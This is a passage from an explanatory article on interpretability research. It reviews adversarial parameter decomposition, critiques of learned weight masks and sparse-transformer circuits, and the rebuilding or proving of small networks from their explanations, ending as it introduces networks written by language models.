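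|---|---|---|---|
| All three | (2, 3) | 5 | 8 |
| Only the one declared necessary | (5, 0) or (0, 4) | 5 | 8 |
| Both invented ones, without the leftover | (5, 4) | 9 | 13 |

The leftover is supposedly unneeded on either input, so removing only the leftover should be harmless, but the last row shows that it isn't. The invented components also fail on new data. For example, on (2, 1) they give 10 and 4, but the right answer is 7.

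The same condition lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the components in a set $S_1$ explain the output on one input and those in $S_2$ explain it on another. If unneeded components are harmless in any combination, the network made of $S_1$ and $S_2$ together still gets both inputs right. In the lookup table, the combined network gets both wrong. A method that allowed such failures could explain every prompt separately without ever explaining the model as a whole.

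### From attributions to adversaries

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which used gradients to estimate which components mattered on each input. One of its test cases was a toy model of "compressed computation" with 100 input features. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that parameter decomposition finds 100 mechanisms in this model's MLP input matrix, one for each feature. But each APD component contains as many numbers as the network has parameters, so 10,000 components for a model with 67 million parameters would take 670 billion numbers.

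Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made the pieces smaller in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called *subcomponents*. For a 3,072 by 768 matrix, a full-sized piece takes 2.4 million numbers and a subcomponent takes 3,840. SPD trains a second network, rather than relying on gradients, to predict which subcomponents are needed for an input, then checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the rest. It worked on harder toy models, including one that stores five features in two dimensions and then passes them through an identity matrix, like the two-dimensional mechanism above. Later work used parameter decomposition to find the induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task.

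Random removal proved too weak a test for language models, because it samples typical removals and can miss the worst ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random removals, they could still find removals of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that made the model's predictions worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because the name APD was taken), adds a search for the most damaging removals during training.

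### How VPD finds subcomponents

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Subcomponent $c$ measures how far the incoming activations point along its read direction $V_c$ and outputs its write direction $U_c$ scaled by that amount. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition. $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture. Including it makes the sum exact by definition, so $\Delta$ should also be small, and the network should always work without it.

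The second network, the *causal importance function*, reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that anyone may remove it. To test this, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

where the tester chooses $r_c$. If $g_c$ is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 0.6, it can go down only to 0.6, and if $g_c$ is 1, it stays at 1. For $\Delta$, the importance is always 0. Ideally, the masked network would make the same predictions as the original for every choice of $r$. Since nobody can try every choice, VPD tries random ones, as well as bad ones that the opponent finds by gradient ascent. It measures the damage by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of predicted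 probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss term | What it penalizes | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions under the worst masks found | Removal in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed predictions under random masks | Removal in any combination |
| Importance minimality | Total importance of all subcomponents | Few needed on any input |
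| Frequency minimality | Importance of subcomponents that many inputs need | Simplicity |
| Delta-L2 | Size of $\Delta$ | Adding up to the weights |

The frequency term is there because a rank-one piece can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some subcomponents, which did one thing when the activations pointed along $V_c$ and another when they pointed the opposite way. Splitting such a piece doesn't lower the importance term. If the piece is needed 64 times, and each half would be needed 32 times, the total is 64 either way. The frequency term multiplies each use by roughly the logarithm of the number of uses, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty from $64 \log_2 65 \approx 385$ to $2 \times 32 \log_2 33 \approx 323$. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this or any of their other losses is the best choice.

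The causal importance function is also an awkward part of the method. The subcomponents describe the original model's weights, but this function, itself an unexplained network, selects which of them each explanation includes. In the main experiment it was an eight-layer transformer with about 540 million parameters, based on its listed dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it was helping to explain. It can also use later text when computing importance at an earlier position. The removal tests are the main check on its selections.

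### What a small language model splits into

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on The Pile. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices and left the embedding and unembedding alone. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end. On average, a position in the text needed 205 of them, or about 2%.

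The next table gives the model's loss with different parts of the decomposition in place, always without $\Delta$. The last column gives the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
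| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the subcomponents capture nearly everything the weights do. However, the roughly 205 that count as needed at each position predict text noticeably less well than the full set, so an explanation that uses only those describes a somewhat worse model.

There is good evidence that VPD's decomposition isn't a lookup table of memorized inputs. If it were, giving VPD more subcomponents should have let it memorize more. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above). Transcoders trained on the same model used almost all the extra features they were given. VPD also reached a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active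 parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained and tested on a range of matching objectives.

### Attention spread over several heads

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the QK product of every head. For head $h$ and a given distance between two tokens, whose rotary rotation is $R$,

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} V_{Q,c} \left( U_{Q,c}^{h\,\top} R\, U_{K,c'}^h \right) V_{K,c'}^\top$$

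The bracket is a single number for each pair of subcomponents, so a researcher can calculate how strongly a pair affects attention at each distance in each head. The calculation uses the weights and, from the data, whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative.

In layer 1 (counting from zero), 15 query and 48 key subcomponents were in use. The largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent are each needed at 97% or more of positions, and their weights indicate that together they direct attention to recent tokens. By the usual definition, head 1 is this layer's previous-token head. But the pair also has substantial weights in other heads, and when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made almost no difference. An explanation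 that located this behaviour in head 1 would describe the algorithm correctly but identify only part of where the layer implements it.

Some pairs are more specialized. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and together with a key subcomponent for "it", it detects phrases like "it is", mostly in head 3 and partly in head 5. The pair sometimes attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. It isn't clear whether this is a flaw in the decomposition or a limitation of the small model itself, though the attention patterns suggest it comes from the model.

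### Six subcomponents or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents needed for this one prediction. When they tested each candidate set by completely removing all other subcomponents, they were left with only six, which form two interpretable paths. One carries the information "female" from "princess" to the next position through attention in layer 3. The other detects that "lost" is a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow. With just these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

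That is higher than in the full model, which should make a reader suspicious. When an opponent could choose which of the other subcomponents to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the opponent from the start kept 150 subcomponents, and even with those, the probability of "her" was only 0.443 in the worst case found. The original six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they don't suppress the paths that lead to other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all 150.

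The short explanation is partly right. Its two paths are also the strongest in the larger set, and removing the last subcomponent of the first path from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". But the short explanation's accuracy doesn't show how much it leaves out.

In a second example, the model has to close the bracket in "< u , v >", and gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the attention-output subcomponents of layer 1 at that position cuts this to 0.015. But the same removal has almost no effect if all the subcomponents marked as unneeded are already gone. A researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that layer 1 doesn't matter here. Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the earlier work on finding subnetworks has this problem, including methods that learn masks without an opponent.

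### How much removal should a decomposition survive?

The damage depends on how many steps the opponent gets to improve its masks. These are the results for the main decomposition, on 128 texts.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. By 160 steps, removing only subcomponents that are supposed to be unneeded has made the predictions far worse than that, so the third condition, taken literally, fails.

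Bushnaq and colleagues argue that, because of superposition, we shouldn't take quite literally the requirement that inactive mechanisms can be removed in any combination without changing the output. Suppose 100 inactive mechanisms each add a little noise to some output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels, and random masks typically leave an error of only about 0.03. But a mask chosen to maximize the error can remove the 50 negative contributions and keep the positive ones, producing an error of 0.5. The network wasn't really using any of these mechanisms, so it would be odd to reject a decomposition for leaving them out.

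To limit this, they make the opponent use the same masks for every text in the batch, so it has to find faults that affect many texts rather than exploit the noise in one. But the figures in the table already include that restriction, which makes it harder to attribute 40.2 to noise alone. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition should survive the removals researchers are likely to make when they study or edit the model. That seems right for editing, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether the subcomponents are the model's actual mechanisms, since the removals people happen to try may not expose a bad split. It's also still unclear whether this decomposition is robust enough for explanations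 of separate prompts to be combined.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent is a real mechanism, changing it should change one behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ":(". They found a subcomponent in the layer 2 MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon but rarely to the same character elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

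The edit worked, although it had some side effects on other text. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to the weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. With 10 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on text near the emoticons but worse on text in general. They say they cherry-picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. The result therefore shows that such an edit is possible, but it provides very little evidence about how often one would work.

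### Decomposing one behaviour at a time

Decomposing a whole network takes a lot of compute, and a researcher may care about only one behaviour. Running the method only on inputs that involve that behaviour takes less compute, but it leaves the subcomponents partly arbitrary. Suppose all the chosen inputs are multiples of (1, 0). A subcomponent that reads along (1, 0) and one that reads along (1, 5) respond identically to all of them. They respond very differently to other inputs, so removing the second could damage unrelated behaviour.

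Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this by training on two streams of text. On the target text, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's predictions even when an opponent removes $\Delta$. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ stays fully on and handles everything the target doesn't involve. The subcomponents therefore don't have to add up to the original weights, but they must not interfere with the model's behavior on other text. On the compressed-computation model, they chose three of the 100 features as the target and recovered exactly those three mechanisms. This took about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

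They then targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer language model. The targeted decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the full one and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language they tried. On English text, the model mostly predicted "the".

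The editing results are more convincing than the emoticon example. In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always continue with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased its completion and barely changed the model's output on other text. Removing subcomponents found without the stream of ordinary text had heavy side effects.

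They also swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention layer and one in an MLP. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside real code. Training had never rewarded this, and they tried the swap only on these two pairs, so the result wasn't picked from many attempts. The swap comes close to the weight-editing test that *Zoom In* proposed, but the task was easy because it involved two short memorized sequences.

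These experiments also bear on whether the decomposition is unique. Two targeted runs on the import prompts in the four-layer model started from different random values and found closely matching subcomponents, especially in their read directions. Full decompositions of the same model agreed much less. When researchers paired each subcomponent with its closest match in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions, where identical results would score 1. The subcomponents in every run must add up to the same weights, but quite different decompositions can evidently meet that requirement.

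### Letting the activations choose

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which one matches the mechanisms the model uses. VPD chooses among them partly by how the model's final output changes when pieces are missing. Cao and colleagues' method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), uses the activations around each matrix instead.

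ASPD learns a sparse set of features from the activations, in the manner of a sparse autoencoder, and ties one rank-one piece of the matrix to each feature. Piece $c$ is on when feature $c$ is active. With $g_c$ equal to 1 or 0 accordingly, the pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output $y = Wx$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\, (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

The same features also have to reconstruct the activations they came from. The training signal comes from the matrix's own output, so it doesn't have to pass back through the later layers, which makes the method practical in larger models.

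Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. For the interpretability score, an AI judge had to pick out the one text in five that didn't activate a given piece, so guessing scores 0.2. For the editing score, they removed the pieces most closely tied to a feature and measured how well the effect was limited to that feature. A score of 1 means this worked no better than removing random pieces.

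| Model | Interpretability, ASPD | Interpretability, VPD | Editing, ASPD | Editing, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

VPD does badly here, but this is limited evidence against it. The comparison comes from the team that proposed ASPD, covers one matrix per model, and used 2 billion training tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues used about 13 billion and warn that several settings need extensive tuning. On their own four-layer model, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder features on a similar test.

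Cao and colleagues also split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 pieces and used them to study how the model identifies the recipient in a sentence. In the attention heads that earlier work had linked to this task, they found pieces with fitting roles. For example, one head in layer 8 helps the model avoid the name that appears twice. Subtracting one query piece and one key piece from that head's weights largely suppressed the attention pattern it uses to do this. Other pieces were coarser than the known mechanism. In an induction head, they found a piece for "token after a name" but none for "token after John".

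ASPD drops much of what made parameter decomposition a test of the weights. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original matrix or be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding losses for both requirements but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. The remaining requirement is that the pieces imitate the matrix's output on ordinary text. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so the objection to transcoders also applies to ASPD. Subtracting a piece from the matrix is always possible, and the editing scores show that this is often useful, but a useful edit is weaker evidence for a mechanism than meeting the four conditions would be.

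## Does a learned weight mask find a circuit or create one?

A *weight mask* specifies which of a network's original weights to keep and which to set to zero. This is simpler than parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into new pieces. Researchers find masks by training them, and this can teach a network something it didn't know. With the right mask, even a network with random weights can classify images. So if a network can still do a task with 5% of its weights, those weights may not be a circuit that the network already used for the task. They seem to meet the weight requirement automatically, since each has exactly the value that training gave it, but the choice of which weights to keep came from training the mask.

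### Training a mask

The researcher freezes the weights $w_i$ and gives each one a trainable score $l_i$. In the method of Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, weight $i$ stays with probability $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1 + e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so they first compute a soft gate

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

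where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 1. They round the gate to $b_i = 0$ or $1$ when running the network, but compute gradients as if they hadn't rounded it. Training minimizes

$$L\big(f(x;\, b \odot w)\big) + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The first term rewards doing the task, and the second lowers the scores so that only useful weights remain. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half.

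Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, use a slightly different gate. They stretch it to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clip it to between 0 and 1, so its value is often exactly 0 or 1. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same gate and rounds it after training.

Csordás and colleagues round their gates to 0 or 1 because a gate of 0.3 would rescale a weight, which could change what the network computes. However, a gate of 0 deletes the weight, and this can also change the computation.

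### A circuit that the network never used

This network has two inputs and five hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad h_5 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$$

$$y = h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4 + h_5$$

The first four neurons cancel, so the network copies $x_1$ for inputs of 0 or 1. We then delete the output weights of $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_5$.

| Inputs | $h_1 + h_2$ | $h_3 + h_4$ | $h_5$ | Full network | Masked network |
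|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The masked network computes XOR using only weights from the original. In the full network, $h_1 + h_2$ also equals XOR, but $h_3$ and $h_4$ cancel it exactly, so it never affects the output. The 32 possible masks of the five output weights produce 18 different functions of these inputs.

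The masked weights $b \odot \theta^*$ are a different point in parameter space from $\theta^*$. The claim that the network does the task with the remaining weights also implies that the deleted weights don't matter, and success after deleting them doesn't test that.

### Masks over random weights

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested the extreme case by training masks over networks with fixed random weights. The table shows test accuracy in percent on two ten-class image tasks, where guessing gives 10%. The simple rule keeps weights that became large, without changing sign, when the researchers trained the network normally. Rescaling multiplies each layer's weights to make up for the deleted ones.

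| Network | Random weights, mask from a simple rule | Random weights, learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 photographs | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

When every weight in a layer had the same size and only the signs were random, the learned masks improved slightly. Masks from the simple rule improved much more, reaching 86.3% on the digits and 41.0% on the photographs. Zhou and colleagues found that pruning works partly because it sets many weights to zero that were already moving towards it, and they conclude that masking is a form of training.

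In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) got masks to work on much harder tasks by keeping the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer. A weight's score rises when its contribution to the next neuron would lower the loss. Their mask of a random Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights, reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes. That matched a fully trained ResNet-34, which has about as many weights as the mask kept. The random weights again had equal size and random signs. With normally distributed weights, the accuracy was 67.95%.

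This works because there are so many masks to choose from. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being good enough, the chance that all $S$ of them fail is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as the network gets wider. On the smaller image tasks, Ramanujan and colleagues got the best accuracy when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range where the number of possible masks is largest. Choosing 30% of 69 million weights takes about 61 million bits, so the mask can store a lot of learned information.

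This also holds for transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built the layers of a translation model by applying different masks to the same random matrix. The model scored 29.45 on a small translation benchmark in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. With trained word embeddings, it scored 34.14, 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

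### Running the same search on random weights

None of this proves that a mask over a trained network learns the task from scratch. Repeating the search on a network with the same design but random weights is one way to test how much a mask could learn. Cao, Sanh and Rush did this with BERT, a 2018 language model, training a small classifier on top of each masked model.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
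|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Finding grammatical dependencies | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Finding names | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |

The trained layers add only 6 points for parts of speech, presumably because the word alone is usually enough to identify its part of speech. They add 33 points for dependencies, a gain that a mask evidently can't produce by itself.

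They also limited the mask to one gate for each of BERT's 72 large matrices, or 72 bits in total, and accuracy on parts of speech and dependencies was still high. A mask that small can't contain a grammar, although the classifier on top was also trained and could have learned some of the task. These controls are good evidence that BERT's trained weights contain grammatical information, but they don't show that BERT uses the selected weights for grammar when no weights are masked.

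Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, tested whether a mask would find a variable that the network doesn't use. They masked neurons within one attention or MLP block so that its outputs formed a separate cluster for each value of a proposed variable. They tried this with $b^2$ in a transformer that computes $a^2 + b \bmod 113$, where $b^2$ plays no part. A linear classifier could read $b^2$ from the activations with 100% accuracy, but the masked block got only 54.9%, where chance is 50%.

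The method can therefore help determine which algorithm a network uses. A network trained to compute $a^2 - b^2$ could square each input and subtract, or it could multiply $a+b$ by $a-b$. Lepori and colleagues found masks for $a^2$ and $-b^2$ but not for $a+b$ or $a-b$, and other tests supported this result. They warn that in real language models, failing to find a mask for a variable isn't evidence that the model doesn't compute it.

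### Deleting the circuit instead

Another control is to invert the mask, deleting the circuit and keeping everything else. If the model relies on the circuit, it should then fail. But this control can make a false circuit look necessary. In the five-neuron network, deleting the false XOR circuit lowers accuracy on XOR from 50% to 25% (counting outputs above 0.5 as "true"). Similarly, Lepori and colleagues found that deleting the neurons selected for $b^2$ destroyed the model's performance, even though those neurons didn't compute $b^2$.

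It helps to compare the damage from deleting a circuit with the damage from deleting other neurons. In GPT-2 Small, Lepori and colleagues found neurons in the layer 6 attention block that track whether a subject is singular or plural. Deleting them made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while deleting the same number of random neurons from outside the circuit did no harm.

Inverted masks are most convincing when the remaining network can do something the mask wasn't trained to preserve. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, $a + b$ and $c + d$, modulo 100. They then trained a mask on the first sum only and inverted it. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, fell to 2% on the first sum but still got 100% on the second. A feedforward network got 20% on the first and 94% on the second. The mask's training never involved the second sum, so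 it couldn't have created the ability to compute it. This is strong evidence that the networks learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights.

### Masking half the layers

To address the results on random networks, Csordás and colleagues also applied their masks to about half the layers and left the others intact. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked layers should produce activations that the intact layers can't use. Accuracy dropped only slightly in nearly every case. The exception was a feedforward network with four layers of 2,000 neurons, which did much worse when its early layers were masked, although still far better than chance. They suspect that this network used several parallel pathways and that the mask had cut some of them in half. A version with 800 neurons per layer didn't have this problem.

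This answers the worry better than inverting the mask does, because it tests whether the selected weights still work with the rest of the network. But it compares only two ways of restoring deleted weights, and a mask could pass both and fail on a third. Csordás and colleagues also found that repeated searches on a small image classifier gave masks with 93% overlap, which shows that the search is stable, but it could still find the same false circuit every time.

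### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

The most prominent recent use of masks is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI. They force most weights to zero throughout training, so each neuron has only a few connections, and then train a mask over neurons and attention channels to isolate the part that does a particular task. These circuits are about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar loss, and deleting them severely damages performance on the task. Each circuit applies to every prompt of a given type, and some are simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in such models are also readable.

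Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories, and the main result mostly held up. The circuits were small and looked sensible, and on two of three tasks the sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than an ordinary model. But Drori also found several signs that these circuits weren't the ones the models actually used.

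The simplest test used a nonsense task. The model should normally continue a sentence about Leo with "he" and one about Rita with "she", but Drori trained a mask to make it say "is" after male names and "when" after female names. The mask succeeded more than 95% of the time with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The choice of 30 nodes could hold enough information to store the new behaviour, since choosing 30 out of, say, 10,000 takes about 290 bits, while sorting ten names into two groups takes only ten.

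Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the original model. One attention head normally attends from the last word to the name, but in the masked model it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that was active on male names in the original model but after masking responded to female names with the opposite sign.

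Training a mask could also yield a circuit that relies on a shortcut. In prompts like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be a pronoun matching the gender of the first person named. Drori trained masks only on prompts where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Of 100 runs, 77 reached a low enough loss to count, and many of those circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it couldn't have been relying on the shortcut.

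Drori's result also weakens another of Csordás and colleagues' conclusions. They trained a mask on simple commands that included "jump" by itself but never combined with other commands. The masked network did badly on those combinations, although the original network could do them. They took this as evidence that the original had separate weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule. Drori's result suggests that the mask may have deleted a general rule in favour of a shortcut that needs fewer weights.

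Part of the problem comes from normalization. If a circuit writes only a little in the right direction and the mask removes most of the rest, the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller $\sigma$ and amplifies that small contribution. When Drori fixed $\sigma$ at its original values, the circuits became much bigger. They generalized better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

Drori's results don't transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though matching a pronoun would have taken around 100 nodes. Drori's criticism is of the masks, and Drori doesn't take it as evidence against training models with sparse weights.

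### Can a stricter test rescue masks?

A parameter-decomposition researcher, commenting on Drori's post, reported the same problem in that field's graphs. If a graph has enough nodes, one can get almost any result from the few that remain after deleting important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter's remedy, which Bushnaq and colleagues also use, is to require that the circuit work no matter which of the other parts are present. The false XOR circuit fails this test because restoring $h_3$ and $h_4$ makes its output zero on every input.

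Another commenter objected that even if you could find a usable screw among enough random scraps of metal, you could still learn something about a real screw's purpose from its shape. The objection is fair for masks over random networks, which show only that a search can succeed without a real circuit. But it doesn't explain the result of Drori's nonsense task, where the search succeeded in a trained model.

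Deleting weights can also reveal a circuit already in the network, which was the aim of removing interference weights in the Transformer Circuits Thread study. One way to tell the difference is to train the mask to match the full model's outputs instead of the correct answers. This would rule out the nonsense task and the XOR circuit, since the full networks never give those outputs. It wouldn't necessarily rule out the pronoun shortcut, which agrees with the full model on most of the prompts used to train the mask. To catch the shortcut, a researcher also has to test the circuit on prompts where the two explanations predict different words.

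## Can a network be rebuilt, or its accuracy proved, from the explanation?

Masking starts with a network that already works and deletes weights from it. A harder test is to build a network from the explanation alone. If the new network does the task, the explanation is sufficient, but the trained network may still do the task in another way. A proof of accuracy avoids this problem because it starts from the trained weights and uses the explanation only to shorten the calculation. Researchers have proved accuracy this way for very small networks, but the accuracy they could guarantee was often well below the real accuracy.

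### Compiling a program into weights

Early on, researchers in the Circuits thread rebuilt curve detectors by hand, and the rebuilt detectors behaved much like the original neurons. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated this work for transformers with a compiler that turns a program into weights.

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation that acts on each token separately becomes an MLP layer. An operation that selects tokens and averages a value over them becomes an attention head, with the selection rule in $W_{QK}$ and the value averaged in $W_{OV}$. The compiler works out which values each variable can take, assigns the operations to layers, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

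One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP layer writes 1 into one dimension of the stream if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then attends equally to every position so far and writes the average of these values into another dimension. On the text "xacx", this gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A longer program sorts a list by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one, then moving each number to the position given by its count.

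Researchers can use compiled models to test interpretability tools because the correct explanation is known in advance. But these models are much tidier than trained ones, with no normalization and no two variables sharing a dimension. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, training only the projection that compresses it. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition. A tool that correctly interprets the original compiled model might still fail on a compressed or trained one.

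### Modular addition from a formula

For modular addition, a short formula can replace the compiler. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, set all the weights of a network with one hidden layer of $D$ ReLU neurons and a prime modulus $P$. Each neuron $d$ gets a nonzero frequency $w_d$ and two random phases, $\phi_{1,d}$ and $\phi_{2,d}$. Its weights from the two inputs and to answer $c$ are

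$$U_{d,a} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi w_d a}{P} + \phi_{1,d}\Big), \quad V_{d,b} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi w_d b}{P} + \phi_{2,d}\Big), \quad W_{c,d} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi w_d c}{P} + \phi_{1,d} + \phi_{2,d}\Big)$$

The outgoing phase is the sum of the two incoming ones, as in the simple neurons of McCracken and colleagues. Averaged over the random phases, a neuron contributes

$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi w_d (a+b-c)}{P}\Big)$$

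to answer $c$. This is the Clock's formula. With more neurons, the random variation averages out. Wang and colleagues prove that the network gets a given pair right with probability at least

$$1 - 2P\exp\!\Big(-\frac{D\,\Delta_P^2}{72}\Big), \qquad \Delta_P = \frac{4}{3\pi^2}\Big(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{P}\Big)$$

The Fourier account is sufficient for a wide enough network, but the required width is enormous. For $P = 113$, the guarantee is negative, and so worthless, until the network has about 9 billion neurons. One reason is that the proof allows every neuron to have the same frequency, which can leave the right answer barely ahead of the next-best one. If the neurons were divided evenly among all the frequencies, the same argument would need only about 21,000 neurons. Much smaller networks built this way may well work, but the proof doesn't cover them.

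Wang and colleagues also found that, in trained networks, neurons that had converged to one frequency tended to have that frequency in all three sets of weights, and their outgoing phase tended to equal the sum of the incoming phases. This is better evidence of how trained networks add than the construction is, because it tests the formula against learned weights.

### Networks written by a language model

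In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text. They asked it what the networks did, how to repair them, and what weights a new network should have. They call this *weight-space programming*. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks, and added control tests and grading rules fixed in advance.

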